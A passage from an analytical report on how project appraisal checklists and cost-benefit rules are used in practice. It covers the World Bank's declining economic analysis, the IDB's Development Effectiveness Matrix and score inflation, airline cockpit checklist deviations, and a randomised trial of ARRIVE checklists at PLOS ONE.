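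The analyst also tends to depend on people who want the project to proceed. Of the 51 project leaders, 41 had hired an outside consultant to do the analysis and ten had done it themselves. Project leaders are also responsible for getting the Board to approve their projects. A consultant who hopes for more work has a reason not to report a return below the hurdle rate.

Analysts have plenty of room to avoid a failing return by adjusting their assumptions. The canal that adds $1.0 million a year for 20 years returns 7.8%. Assuming somewhat better crop yields raises the annual benefit to $1.15 million and the return to 9.7%. Assuming also that the canal will last 25 years raises the return to 10.6%, and the project passes. Both changes are easy to defend, but an analyst who started with a return of 15% would have no reason to look for them.

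Project leaders said that country and sector directors rarely commented on the economic analysis and were much more interested in procurement, financial management and the Bank's safeguard rules. The analysis typically had a budget of 18 days and about $16,000.

Fourteen of the project leaders said that, in their experience, someone had altered cost-benefit results at the request of a key decision maker, while 34 said this had not happened. Some of the fourteen may have had in mind a manager who spotted a mistake rather than improper pressure, and the answers do not show how often results changed. Still, fourteen is a high number for a practice that staff have reason not to admit.

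Evidence also suggests that the estimates are too optimistic, though late timing is not the only possible cause. Analysts generally assumed that everything would go according to plan, even when another part of the same appraisal listed serious risks. If the canal meant to add $1.6 million a year has a one-in-four chance of delivering nothing, its expected benefit is $1.2 million a year and its return is 10.3%, but an appraisal based on the plan would still show 15%. One comparison of road projects in China suggests that much of the optimism comes early. Estimates for roads financed by the World Bank were 5.5 percentage points lower just before construction than when the projects were first considered. If pressure after the decision were the main source of bias, the later estimates should have been higher.

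### Which returns staff recalculated

When a project closes, staff can replace the forecasts with actual results and recalculate the return. IEG found that, among projects with a return at appraisal, staff were more likely to do this for those it rated satisfactory than for those it rated unsatisfactory. The difference in probability averaged 0.18 before 1987 and 0.24 afterwards. In the sectors where staff seldom calculated returns, they almost never recalculated one for a project with the lowest rating.

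Some missing returns may have an innocent explanation, since badly managed projects often keep poor records, and IEG found that missing data were a particular problem for weak performers. A team that never finished a canal, for example, may not have measured crop yields either. Staff also had little to gain from publishing a low return for their own work. And a missing return may itself have lowered some ratings, because IEG's raters see the final return and may be harsher on a project that lacks one. The review did not separate these causes.

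Recalculating returns more often for successful projects than for unsuccessful ones can inflate the reported average only slightly. If 80 successful projects each return 20% and 20 unsuccessful ones each return 5%, the true average is 17%. If staff recalculate the return for 80% of the successes and 55% of the failures, the reported average is 17.8%.

The larger uncertainty is about projects whose return nobody calculated. Of 1,299 projects that closed after 1990 with a reported final return, only 24 had a negative one. Either the Bank almost never financed projects that lost money for society, or most such projects have no calculated return.

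This makes it hard to interpret the doubling of the median return at closing, from 12% in the late 1980s to 24% in 2008. IEG's preferred explanation was that borrowing countries had moved towards market-oriented policies. Average returns were higher after such reforms in 43 of the 47 countries it examined, and its ratings of projects also rose in the same five sectors. IEG found no statistically significant effect of changes in selective recalculation, but it called the evidence too thin to rule out bias. By the mid-2000s, returns at closing had also caught up with those forecast at appraisal, which IEG thought was probably a coincidence of two unrelated trends rather than a sign of better forecasting.

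### Benefits that are hard to price

The strongest defence of the staff is that they could not always do what the policy demanded. An analyst can value a new bridge by the time and fuel it saves drivers, but valuing a better school curriculum or a more capable finance ministry is much harder. In some community projects, villagers choose what to build after the Bank has approved the money, so nobody knows at appraisal what the benefits will be.

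Ward (2019) argues in *Cost-Benefit Analysis Theory versus Practice at the World Bank 1960 to 2015* that the Bank's method had become less suitable for its work. The Bank adopted it in 1975 to assess private goods and infrastructure in countries where trade barriers badly distorted prices. Later reforms reduced those distortions, and private investors took over some of the projects. Development lenders turned to public goods and market failures, for which another method would have been more useful. The Bank produced a manual and guidelines for that method in the 1990s, but it never published an authoritative book that staff would have taken as official policy. This account fits the shift between sectors well, but it explains less convincingly why staff in the five sectors with a long tradition of analysis also did less of it.

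IEG accepted that some benefits are hard to price and recommended revising the policy. But it objected to treating benefits as either fully measurable or not measurable at all. A team could at least calculate how large the unpriced benefits would have to be to justify the project's cost. If a $10 million project improves medical records for 500,000 patients, for instance, it has to be worth about $20 to each of them, and a reader can judge whether that is plausible. IEG found no project team that had made this calculation.

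Transport appraisals were particularly good at comparing alternatives because the standard spreadsheets for roads require it. The comparison was acceptable in 24 of 28 transport appraisals, but in only 18 of 58 appraisals outside transport and energy. Across all sectors, IEG's consultants rated the economic analysis acceptable or good in 54% of large projects from 2007 and 2008, down from 70% in similar reviews in the 1990s. The share rated very poor also fell, from 7% to 1%.

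### The managers' response

The Bank's managers disputed how bad the record was. They reviewed the 795 investment operations approved between July 2007 and December 2009 and found that more than half included a rate of return. After checking a random sample of 120 of the rest, they concluded that at least 72% of all operations strictly met the policy. In another 12%, they considered the analysis acceptable in substance but not rigorous enough.

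Both sets of figures could be right. The managers looked at newer projects, from a period with more infrastructure lending. They also counted the alternatives the policy allows, while IEG's long-term figures include only rates of return. But the managers were assessing compliance with a policy they were responsible for enforcing, and even by their count, more than a quarter of operations may have fallen short of its strict terms.

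They also cited ratings by the Bank's Quality Assurance Group, which found the economic rationale satisfactory or better in 96% of recent projects. That is far above the 54% from IEG's consultants, but the two groups were not grading quite the same thing. The 96% also includes projects rated only marginally satisfactory. The Quality Assurance Group rated the projects after the Board had approved them, so its ratings could not have stopped a weak project.

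Members of the Board committee that discussed the review in 2010 called it unacceptable that staff simply disregarded Bank policies. They asked why managers had neither acted on the decline nor changed the rule. A 1992 report had already found that the Bank was not using economic analysis effectively, and several later reports had broadly agreed, according to the World Bank's *Evaluation of Cost-Benefit Analysis in Bank Projects*, the paper that set out the plan for the review.

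In presenting the review, the World Bank evaluation office recommends preparing the estimates before decisions are made and taking responsibility for them away from people with a vested interest in the outcome. The managers accepted the review's two broad conclusions, that the policy needed revising and the analysis needed to be more rigorous and objective, and promised a new policy.

### Evidence since 2010

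In new guidance, the Bank later asked teams to explain what would happen without the project and why the public sector should pay for it. *Special Study on Benchmarking the Quality of Project Economic Analysis* (Ezemenari and Ye, 2017) examined projects that ended between 1975 and 2015. The share with a reported rate of return fell from 70% to 36% over that period, both in South Asia and in the Bank's other regions. Many of the later projects began before the new guidance, so the 2015 figure is weak evidence of whether the guidance worked.

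Ezemenari and Ye also found that projects with a reported return performed better, after accounting for differences between countries and projects. This is weaker evidence for cost-benefit analysis than it appears, because one of their measures counts a project as analysed only if it had a return at both appraisal and completion. Staff recalculated returns less often for failing projects, so that measure would be associated with success even if the analysis had improved nothing. An older study that they cite avoids this problem by rating the analysis before approval. It found that projects with poor analysis were seven times as likely to be performing unsatisfactorily by their third year as projects with good analysis. However, a capable team may produce both a good analysis and a good project.

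The more recent *Do Climate Targets Affect Lending at the World Bank?* (Kenny 2025) covers the 347 projects that the Bank counted as climate finance in 2024. Of these, 148 had a rate of return that excluded the value of lower carbon emissions, and another 26 had one only with that value included. In total, 174 projects, or about half, had a rate of return. The sample includes loans in support of government policy, which routinely have no rate of return, so the share among investment projects alone would be higher. The overall figure can't be compared directly with IEG's 25%.

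Kenny also read 50 appraisal documents, not chosen at random, to see whether pricing carbon emissions affected what the Bank financed. He found no project that would have failed its hurdle rate once emissions were priced, and no whole project that passed only because of that price. The Bank may have dropped high-emission projects before appraisal, where an outsider can't see them, or the calculation may have made no difference. Kenny describes rates of return as "easy to manipulate", and in his account one Turkish appraisal amounted to a statement that the project would have a high return if it had a high return.

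The hurdle also varies. The Bank traditionally used about 10%, but its guidance now favours rates based on a country's expected economic growth. A sea wall in the Marshall Islands had a return of less than 2% and passed because its hurdle was 1.4%. A lower hurdle may well be justified in slow-growing countries, but differences in growth between countries can't explain different hurdles within one country. In Jamaica, a social protection project used a rate of 5% and an education project used 10%, so a return of 7% would have passed in the first project and failed in the second.

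## The Inter-American Development Bank's approval checklist and its later reviews

Staff at the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) almost always complete their checklist, whereas World Bank staff often left out the economic analysis that their own policy required. The IDB began using its scored checklist, the Development Effectiveness Matrix, with the loans it approved in 2009. *Evaluation of the Development Effectiveness Framework* (2024), by the bank's Office of Evaluation and Oversight, reports that 98% of projects since then have had one. It is harder to establish whether the answers were accurate and whether anybody acted on them. The same office examined both questions in 2010, using the first full year of loans.

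### From 73 answers to one score

In 2009 the matrix for government-backed loans had 73 yes/no questions. Forty-two of them concerned evaluability and went into four of the matrix's seven sections: programme logic, monitoring and evaluation, economic performance, and risk management. The project team started answering when the project was still a short outline and finished after writing the full proposal. The bank's Office of Strategic Planning and Development Effectiveness then reviewed each answer and either kept or reversed it.

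Each section was worth up to ten points, however many questions it contained, so a question in a short section counted for more than one in a long section. The bank then combined the four evaluability sections, counting the first two double. If the result is also out of ten, the formula is:

overall score = (2 × programme logic + 2 × monitoring and evaluation + economic performance + risk management) ÷ 6

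After both steps, the heaviest question counted 42 times as much as the lightest. The IDB's evaluators found no analysis behind these differences. They pointed out that a project could score five points, which the bank regarded as adequate, with no diagnosis of the problem, no logical solution and no results matrix (the table of indicators and targets). All three belong to the programme logic section, and a proposal that scored zero there would still reach five overall if it averaged 7.5 on the other three sections. The evaluators suggested setting a minimum for each section instead.

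The managers who reviewed a proposal for approval received a version of the matrix that showed the section scores without the questions behind them. A manager who saw a 7 for programme logic could not tell whether the team had lost three points for missing data or for a solution that did not fit the problem. The manager therefore had little basis for asking the team to fix anything specific.

Loans to private companies had a separate matrix, in which reviewers judged matters such as a project's effect on innovation instead of ticking yes or no. The evaluators thought this version prompted better discussion. But the bank had also let it replace the parts of the loan document that set out a project's objectives and logic, so it was often hard to tell why the bank was making the loan. The evaluators largely blamed this change for a fall in the evaluability of private-sector loans.

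### How the evaluators rated the 2009 loans

The evaluation office used its own method, which it had already applied to the loans approved in 2001 and 2005. For 2009 it covered all 147 approved projects. A team leader and at least three colleagues, none of whom had helped to prepare the project, read the loan document and its annexes and wrote a note of four to six pages on its strengths and weaknesses. They discussed the note with a central panel, which could ask for changes. The team and panel, at least seven people in all, then jointly rated the project on nine aspects of evaluability, using a four-point scale on which 1 and 2 meant inadequate and 3 and 4 meant adequate.

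| Aspect of the project | Number adequate, out of 147 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of the problem | 2 | 1.4% |
| Objectives | 8 | 5.4% |
| Project logic | 6 | 4.1% |
| Assumptions and risks | 6 | 4.1% |
| Output indicators | 68 | 46.3% |
| Output baselines | 52 | 35.4% |
| Outcome indicators | 11 | 7.5% |
| Outcome baselines | 6 | 4.1% |
| Monitoring and evaluation | 23 | 15.6% |

Outputs are the goods and services a project delivers, such as training courses, and outcomes are the resulting changes in people's lives. A baseline is the value of an indicator before the project starts. The table shows that teams were much better at specifying outputs than outcomes.

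Some of the faults were obvious. The documents for a Jamaican road loan did not give the share of the network in disrepair or the cost of maintaining it. A project to improve storm drainage in Managua had several indicators about coffee production, which its documents mentioned nowhere else. A loan for a Mexican wind farm was supposed to have a "demonstration effect", although it refinanced an existing investment.

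Only two of 147 projects passed, so the standard may be too high. A test that nearly every project fails is not much better at separating good projects from bad than one that nearly every project passes. Comparing ratings over time is more informative, because the office had applied the same method before. Between 2005 and 2009, average ratings fell on every aspect except risks. The reviewers may have become stricter, but lending had also grown from $6.9 billion to $14.4 billion, which the evaluators noted put extra demands on staff time.

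About $12.2 billion of the 2009 lending went to projects without an adequate rating for diagnosis, objectives, logic or risks. That is 85% of the total, compared with 57% in 2005. (The 2010 review gives 88% for 2009, but its own dollar figures work out to 85%.)

### Checking the form against its own questions

The planning office's figures for the same year were very different. In them, 75% of projects scored five or more, and 93% of the forms had "yes" marked for whether the main problem was clearly identified.

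Comparing that 93% with the evaluators' 1.4% exaggerates the disagreement, because the two groups applied different standards. A clear statement of the problem could earn a yes on the form, but the evaluators also expected data and an account of causes. The format also favoured a yes. For another question, which asked whether the proposal provided empirical evidence of the problem, even one statistic about a minor part of the project would justify a yes.

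The evaluators therefore ran a second check, closer to independent re-scoring. For 33 projects, they compared the answers on the form with the evidence in the loan documents. The evidence contradicted the rating in 41.7% of cases. The table shows how the rate varied.

| Part of the form | Ratings that the evidence contradicted |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 73.2% |
| Risk matrix | 72.7% |
| Quality of the results matrix | 54.5% |
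| Measures to reduce risks | 42.4% |
| Evaluation | 25.1% |
| Monitoring | 22.2% |
| Economic rate of return | 16.7% |
| Cost-effectiveness | 15.2% |

This is stronger evidence of inaccurate answers than the 1.4%, because a stricter definition of a good diagnosis can't explain it as easily. The pattern also makes sense, since checking whether a document contains a calculated rate of return is fairly easy, while judging the quality of a diagnosis or a risk matrix leaves more room for generosity.

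However, the evaluators were not neutral, because the matrix competed with their own method. The bank's Board had told managers to justify any departure from that method, and the evaluators complained that the managers had not done so. A re-check by people with no stake in either tool would have been more convincing, and 33 projects is a small sample.

They also doubted that a checklist was the right tool. Pilots and surgeons use checklists to avoid skipping a step in a routine that others have studied thoroughly. A project team faces a new situation, and its main risk is misunderstanding the problem. The form had questions about whether a proposal contained a diagnosis and described a solution, but none about whether the solution followed from the diagnosis.

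### What project teams said in reply

The evaluators sent their notes to management for comment and received replies on 111 of the 147 projects. They changed the text of 33 notes, mostly in minor ways, and the ratings of five projects. So the replies exposed few outright errors, at least by the evaluators' own judgement. The account of the teams' arguments also comes from the evaluators' summary.

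In 71% of replies, the teams blamed the loan preparation rules. They most often said the missing information was in the annexes because the main document had a page limit. The evaluators had read every annex and answered that the teams rarely said where to look. Some annexes contained excellent analysis and others were irrelevant. One Belize loan had about 600 pages of annexes, which mostly described social sectors and their problems but had no data on why some groups received services and others did not.

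In 34% of the replies, the team said it would settle the details once the project was under way. Bank rules allowed this if the proposal stated what was missing and how the team would fill the gap, but the evaluators found that the proposals had not done so. In another 16%, the team cited a lack of time or money. The evaluators did not try to verify these claims but thought management should investigate them.

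Many teams also objected to the standard itself. In 46% of replies they said it did not apply to their type of project, often an emergency, transport or private-sector loan, and in 41% they said it was too high. Their best point, on diagnosis, was that a team may not need to prove again for each country that a certain kind of programme works if researchers have already shown that it does. The evaluators accepted such general research, but only if the project had indicators to measure whether the expected effect occurred locally.

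### What the approval meetings discussed

A government-backed loan first went to an eligibility meeting of middle managers and later to a quality review, which was supposed to be the main check on the project's design. The evaluators read the 2009 minutes of both and counted how often each topic came up.

| Topic | Eligibility meetings | Quality reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 64% | 23% |
| Project logic | 24% | 16% |
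| Diagnosis | 19% | 20% |
| Objectives | 12% | 5% |
| Monitoring and evaluation | 10% | 9% |
| Outcome indicators | 7% | 6% |
| Outcome baselines | 2% | 3% |

Participants seldom discussed any aspect of evaluability other than risks, mostly financial and environmental ones. They spent more time on contract terms, procurement and the conditions for paying out money. The minutes of the quality reviews record no discussion of the matrix.

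The quality review was nominally a meeting, but in practice departments sent written comments, and the project team compiled and answered them. The legal department commented on 67% of projects, while the planning office, which knew the most about evaluability, commented on 3%. The lawyers had started to point out missing diagnoses and inconsistent data, apparently because nobody else was doing it. The reviews almost never led to a substantive decision about a project's content.

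The Operations Policy Committee gave senior managers a last opportunity to intervene. It discussed ten of the year's projects and cleared them all with few changes, and the matrix does not appear in its minutes. A review at the bank could have real consequences, since the credit meetings for private-sector loans decided matters such as collateral and how much the bank should lend. But those meetings concentrated on whether the borrower would repay, and there is no sign that evaluability affected any of their decisions.

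Minutes don't record informal conversations, and project teams told the evaluators that they often discussed the form with the planning office. These discussions may have improved some weak proposals, but the time records suggest that they were short. The planning office's staff spent an average of eight hours per project on the matrix according to the evaluators, or 11 hours by the office's own estimate. Project teams later revised only 16% of the projects that the office had validated.

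On this evidence, an unfavourable answer on the matrix hardly ever changed a decision in 2009. However, the matrix was still new, and a low score did not yet stop a loan.

### When five points became the condition for approval

That changed in 2010, when the bank's governors, who represent the member countries, required every proposal to score at least five for evaluability before it could go to the Board. The requirement was part of their agreement to increase the bank's capital. According to the planning office's figures, a quarter of the 2009 projects would have scored below five.

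In early 2011 the IDB's evaluators proposed a procedure to focus discussion on the project instead of its score. The quality review would become a live meeting where the planning office presented its written assessment. The office would score the proposal only after the project team had corrected the weaknesses. The bank's executive vice-president would send back a project that fell short, unless the president asked for a waiver. The evaluators wanted anyone who let a weak project through to do so openly and by name.

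According to the IDB Office of Evaluation and Oversight, the minimum score turned the matrix from an "information tool" into a "filter tool". The bank had designed it to show how projects differed, especially which ones rested on strong evidence and which were more experimental. Teams had previously been able to admit that an innovative project had little evidence behind it without much harm, but now that admission could keep the project from the Board. Scores rose on average and differed less between projects, and the average stayed above eight out of ten from 2011 to 2022.

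Impact evaluations are the clearest example of how teams gained points. An impact evaluation estimates what a project achieved by comparing the people it served with similar people it did not serve. The form gave points for planning such an evaluation, so teams often proposed one to raise their score. Proposing a study took little effort, but the study itself would be expensive and years away. The planning office later changed the form to remove this incentive.

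Teams made empty promises of this kind even before there was a minimum score. The 2010 review describes a loan document with plans for an impact evaluation "based on an experimental design" but no mention of the control group such a design needs. The minimum score gave teams a stronger reason to make such promises.

The rule was meant to improve projects, and some of the rise may have been real improvement, even where teams added baselines because they needed the points. The files of completed projects help to show how much.

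### High scores on projects with poor indicators

When a loan closes, the project team reports the results and the evaluation office checks the report. In its 2023 checks, the office found that 27% of government-backed projects had problems with their logic or monitoring that dated from the original design. The projects with weak logic had all received favourable ratings for it on the matrix.

Eighteen projects had indicators that were inadequate or too few, yet 15 of them had received perfect scores on the matrix for the quality of their outcome indicators, baselines and data sources.

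The office started with 18 projects that had poor indicators and looked back at their scores, so the 15 perfect scores it found don't show how often perfect scores were wrong overall. Judging how informative a perfect score is also requires the share of projects with good indicators that received one. If that share was also 83% (15 of 18), a perfect score carried no information about the quality of the indicators. If it was 100%, a perfect score was slightly reassuring and anything less was a serious warning. Some of the original answers may also have been correct under the rules at the time, because the bank approved these projects between 2010 and 2018 and its criteria for a good indicator changed over time.

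Around 2018, the planning office noticed that teams were substantially changing their results matrices between the Board's approval and the start of the project, so a team could pass the checklist with one set of indicators and run the project with another. Some teams also changed indicators and targets late in the project, or even while writing the final report.

The bank responded by requiring final reports from 2018 to use the indicators from the start-up plan, and in 2020 the planning office began to check those indicators as well. Staff now complain that the rule is too rigid, because a project can run for many years in changing conditions and a formal revision needs the Board's approval. Letting teams change their targets freely would make it impossible to tell whether they met them, but making changes very difficult may force teams to pursue aims that no longer make sense.

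### Reviewers who help to write the form

The planning office checks the matrix and also helps project teams fill it in. In 2010 its staff were involved in more than forty projects. In some they only gave advice, while in others a staff member joined the team and took charge of the project's evaluation plan. The bank's 2006 reorganisation plan had warned against this kind of arrangement because it blurs responsibility and exposes reviewers to pressure to get loans approved.

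In 2010, the evaluators recommended that one part of the bank support teams and another check their work. Their 2011 proposal would have barred the reviewing unit from joining project teams. But the 2024 evaluation still describes two kinds of help from the planning office, an ordinary review of the proposal and "in-depth support", in which one of its staff joins the project team.

Project teams particularly valued the second kind and said it improved their projects. This is plausible because writing a good outcome indicator takes skill, and 65% of the team leaders and operations analysts who answered the 2024 survey had received no training on the matrix. A reviewer who only marks the form can tell them an indicator is poor but may not have time to show them how to write a better one.

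In-depth support from the planning office makes a high score harder to interpret. If one of the office's specialists writes the evaluation plan and a colleague gives it full marks, the score partly reflects the office's opinion of its own work. This is hard to avoid in a small unit. Nine people did all the reviewing in 2009, and three of them accounted for 75% of the hours. The bank could test how much this matters by comparing projects that had in-depth support with similar ones that did not. If the support works, the supported projects should have better results at completion, as well as higher checklist scores.

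The planning office validates the evaluability section, but the sector manager gives the matrix final approval as part of the project package. No unit reviews the section on risk. The 2024 evaluation recommended making the planning office responsible for ensuring quality, in addition to its present role of advice and support, and giving it the resources to do so.

### What the matrix improved

Staff who remember the earlier system say the matrix (abbreviated DEM) made a real difference. One told the evaluators that "before the DEM, projects were poetry." The matrix established that every project should have a defined problem, evidence for its solution, a table of measurable results and a plan for monitoring them. Few development banks had anything like it at the time. Even a team that completes the form grudgingly has to produce these elements, which later evaluators can then check.

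The evaluation office also tried to measure the effect on project outcomes. It analysed 1,428 closed projects approved between 2001 and 2022, comparing those that used the matrix, the bank's new progress reports, or both with those that used neither. It used a statistical procedure to choose which of 87 characteristics of the projects, countries and teams to adjust for.

Projects with at least one of the two tools had an average of 15% of their funding cancelled, compared with 20% for the others. The estimated reduction was 12 percentage points for projects that had only the matrix, while the progress reports alone had no significant effect. Cancellations are among the best predictors of a poor final rating.

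Projects with the tools also took 14 months longer on average. Most of that delay was associated with the progress reports, and the estimated delay for projects with only the matrix was about four months. A bank might well accept four months for better-prepared projects, but the borrowing country also waits longer for its road or clinic.

These estimates are weaker than they look because the analysis mostly compares older projects with newer ones. Both tools became compulsory in 2009, shortly after the bank had reorganised its departments and introduced a new approval process. The evaluators adjusted for trends over time and tested their results in several ways, but acknowledged that some unmeasured difference between the two periods could still account for part of the effect. They also could not estimate whether the matrix made projects more effective, because the bank had no comparable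 measure for earlier projects.

A separate analysis covered 423 projects that the office had checked between 2017 and 2023. It tested which of more than 300 project characteristics predicted the final ratings. The score for programme logic was among the main predictors of effectiveness, meaning how far a project achieved its stated objectives, but the overall matrix score was not. Projects with a more convincing explanation of how their activities would solve the problem were more likely to achieve their objectives.

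So the form collected useful information, but the total score obscured it. When nearly every project scores above eight, the remaining differences in the total may depend on details that have little to do with success. As with the World Bank's economic analyses, a good programme logic score may partly reflect a capable team. If so, coaching a weak team to score well on that section would help less than the prediction suggests. Either way, a manager could use the subscore to find risky projects.

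### What staff thought of it

By 2024, almost half of team leaders (49%) considered the matrix "not useful at all" or only "slightly useful". The section they liked best shows how a project fits the bank's strategic priorities; 67% of team leaders and 80% of operations analysts found it useful. That section does not count towards the evaluability score.

In the survey, 76% of team leaders said that getting a loan approved by the Board earned the most recognition in their unit. Interviewees explained that approval is largely within the bank's control and takes months, while results depend on the borrowing government and may take many years. These incentives encourage teams to obtain a score of five before the Board meeting but give them little reason to revisit it afterward. The bank originally planned to recalculate the score during each project and again at the end, which would have given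 teams such a reason. It never did so, citing limited resources and other priorities.

### Results since the minimum score

The matrix was meant to show whether a project's results could be measured, not whether they would be good, so a project can score well and still fail. Scores averaged above eight, but of the completed government-backed projects that the evaluation office checked between 2017 and 2023, 57% were successful overall and 33% were effective.

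The reasons for poor ratings are therefore more informative than the ratings. The IDB Office of Evaluation and Oversight's *IDB Group Project Performance* (2025) covers 76 of the bank's operations. Of these, 63% had a positive overall rating, up from 47% the year before, and 41% had a positive rating for effectiveness. Of the 45 operations without a positive effectiveness rating, 37 had missed targets, often because of the COVID-19 pandemic or problems in local institutions. Of the same 45, 33 had shortcomings in their reporting, most commonly inadequate indicators and missing data, so at least 25 had both problems.

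The matrix is meant to prevent those reporting failures, but they affected almost three quarters of the projects with poor effectiveness ratings. This suggests that the matrix still missed many of them, or that teams did not carry out the plans that had earned the points. The overall rating has improved, which is encouraging, but there are too few projects a year to attribute the improvement to any change in the form yet.

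Most of these loans probably also predate the bank's more recent corrections. Since 2020, the matrix has included questions on whether each specific objective has at least one result the project can achieve before it closes, and whether the evaluation plan explains how to assess that objective. The bank also gave more weight to the quality of the results matrix, and its reviewers shifted their attention from the evidence for a project towards its indicators. These changes address the faults the evaluators kept finding at completion.

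In March 2024 the bank's governors approved a new strategy that names development effectiveness as its first major reform. The evaluation published the following month recommended revising the score so that it again distinguished more evaluable projects from less evaluable ones. It also recommended that reviewers assess, before approval, both the lessons of earlier operations and an explicit account of how the project is supposed to produce its results. The bank already required such an account in the report at the end of a project, when it was too late to change the design.

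## Why checklists are completed without being used, and whether fuller use improves results

Incentives explain some unused checklists but not all. Project teams at the Inter-American Development Bank had an obvious reason to fill in their form without much thought, since their loans needed a minimum score. The two pilots at Bedford had no such reason to skip the flight-control check, which existed to protect their own lives, but they skipped it anyway.

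Researchers have proposed several other explanations, which differ in where they predict the problem will appear and what they suggest would reduce it.

### Competing explanations

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them to. A hospital with a safety checklist looks properly run, whatever happens in its operating theatres. To preserve that appearance without disrupting the work, managers keep the procedure but let staff work without following it, which sociologists call decoupling. If Meyer and Rowan are right, when a ministry makes a checklist compulsory, staff will soon record it as completed for nearly every operation but carry on operating as before.

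In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, put more of the blame on auditing. Auditors can't watch every operation, so they tend to examine whatever leaves a record, and staff learn to produce good records. This suggests that if auditors only ask whether a form exists, staff will produce forms, but if auditors compare the form with the work, the part of the work they look at should improve.

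A simpler possibility is that people are busy. A nurse who answers the phone halfway through a checklist may resume at the wrong item. If busyness is the cause, omissions should be more common at hectic moments and on days when work is running late.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, described a slower process in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. As the shuttle kept returning safely, the engineers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. If the same process applies to checklists, shortcuts will spread as people skip steps without incident, until a whole group takes them and no longer thinks of them as violations.

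The problem may instead be the checklist itself. An item may repeat something staff have just done, or come up when they can't deal with it. If so, different users should tend to skip the same items, and rewriting those items should help more than telling people to try harder.

### What observers saw in the cockpit

Degani and Wiener observed airline crews and described examples of checklist misuse, but did not count them. Crews ran several items together in a single call and response, saw a switch as correctly set when it was not, and lost their place after interruptions. Degani and Wiener attributed part of the problem to poor design, and many airlines used their guidance to rewrite checklists.

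*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a study for NASA, reports how often airline crews departed from procedure. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from the cockpit and noted every departure he could see, however small. He recorded 899, of which 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring (the pilots' duty to watch the instruments, the flight path and each other), and 314 involved operating the aircraft.

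| Departure from checklist procedure | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Setting items while reading the list, instead of setting them first and then checking | 48 |
| Answering without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| Omitting an item, or giving an incomplete or incorrect response | 42 |
| Starting the checklist at a bad time | 31 |
| Reciting the checklist from memory | 17 |
| Failing to call for the checklist | 13 |

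The average flight had 3.2 checklist deviations, but crews had many chances to deviate. One of the airlines had ten checklists with a total of 197 calls and responses. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of opportunities, so these pilots did use their checklists most of the time. About a third of the 60 flights had no checklist deviations, while 29 had between three and 13.

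The most common deviation suggests a problem with the procedure. Pilots are supposed to set a series of switches from memory, in a fixed order, and then use a shorter checklist to confirm the most critical ones. If they go straight to the checklist, they skip the steps that are not on it. At one airline, most crews handled a descent checklist this way, which led Dismukes and Berman to suspect that the prescribed procedure did not suit real flights. Another checklist required crews to pause partway through and wait for the right moment to tell the flight attendants to sit down. The airline revised it during the study.

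Crews on the 15 late flights did not deviate significantly more than crews on the 42 on-time flights. However, 15 late flights could easily be too few to show a moderate effect, and crews that are on time may be hurrying to stay that way. Berman also saw crews omit many items when nothing had interrupted them.

Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a task critical to the flight and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

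A pilot can also go through every item on a checklist and miss the problem. In 2005, a Boeing 737 operated by Helios Airways left Cyprus with its pressurisation system set to manual, apparently by maintenance staff. The crew did not notice during preflight procedures or two later checklists. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots who have seen a switch in the right position thousands of times may look at it and see what they expect, or give the standard answer without realising they have not looked. They call their explanations somewhat speculative. Berman, who observed from a seat in the cockpit, could see where a pilot's head was turned but not what the pilot noticed.

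If so, some checks fail because conscientious people have repeated them so often, which none of the other explanations covers.

### Landing after an unfavourable check

The clearest case of crews overriding a check came during landing. An approach is "stabilised" when the aircraft has the right speed, position and configuration to land. The airlines set a final height, 1,000 or 500 feet, which worked like an approval gate. A crew that had not stabilised the aircraft by that height had to abandon the approach.

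Berman saw 11 unstabilised approaches. Two crews corrected the problem before the final height. Of the nine that did not, one abandoned the approach and eight landed. An unfavourable answer therefore changed the decision in one case out of nine. All eight stabilised the aircraft before touchdown, though one did so only at 200 feet and landed further along the runway than intended.

Vaughan's account fits these landings well, because every safe landing makes the rule look stricter than it needs to be. Pilots also get little feedback about smaller lapses. In a sample of 31 flights, 460 of 518 deviations had no visible effect. Across all 60 flights, only 14% of the checklist deviations were corrected, and only one of the 48 cases in which a crew set items while reading the list.

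But decoupling could also explain the same landings. Dismukes and Berman warn that if an airline forbids any departure from its landing rule while pressing crews hard to be punctual, pilots will conclude that the rule is only for show.

If pairs of pilots develop bad habits together, those who have flown together should deviate more than new pairs. The Bedford pilots fit that pattern, but the airline crews did not. Crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations of all kinds per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews, although the difference was clear only in operating the aircraft, not in checklist use. Shortcuts may still spread through a whole airline, regardless of which pilots fly together.

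### A randomised test of asking for a form

ARRIVE, published in 2010, is a set of guidelines on what a paper about animal experiments should report, such as how the researchers assigned animals to groups and decided how many to use. Many journals endorsed the guidelines, but reporting barely improved.

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines*, tested whether requiring a completed checklist would improve compliance. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2015 into two groups. In one group, the journal emailed authors that their manuscript could not advance until they had completed an ARRIVE checklist giving the page where they had addressed each item. The other group went through the usual process. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial.

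The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Two trained assessors scored each one on 38 items without knowing which group it came from, and a third settled their disagreements. No paper in either group met every item. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items without the request and 39.5% with it. Only one item improved by a statistically significant amount. The share of papers that adequately described the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. The request also added about three days to the typical manuscript's time in the editorial office.

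The requirement was weaker than the email implied, because the journal sent a manuscript on even if its authors ignored two requests for the form. Even so, the journal received forms for 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group (91%), and those papers looked much like the group as a whole. No one at the journal compared the forms with the manuscripts.

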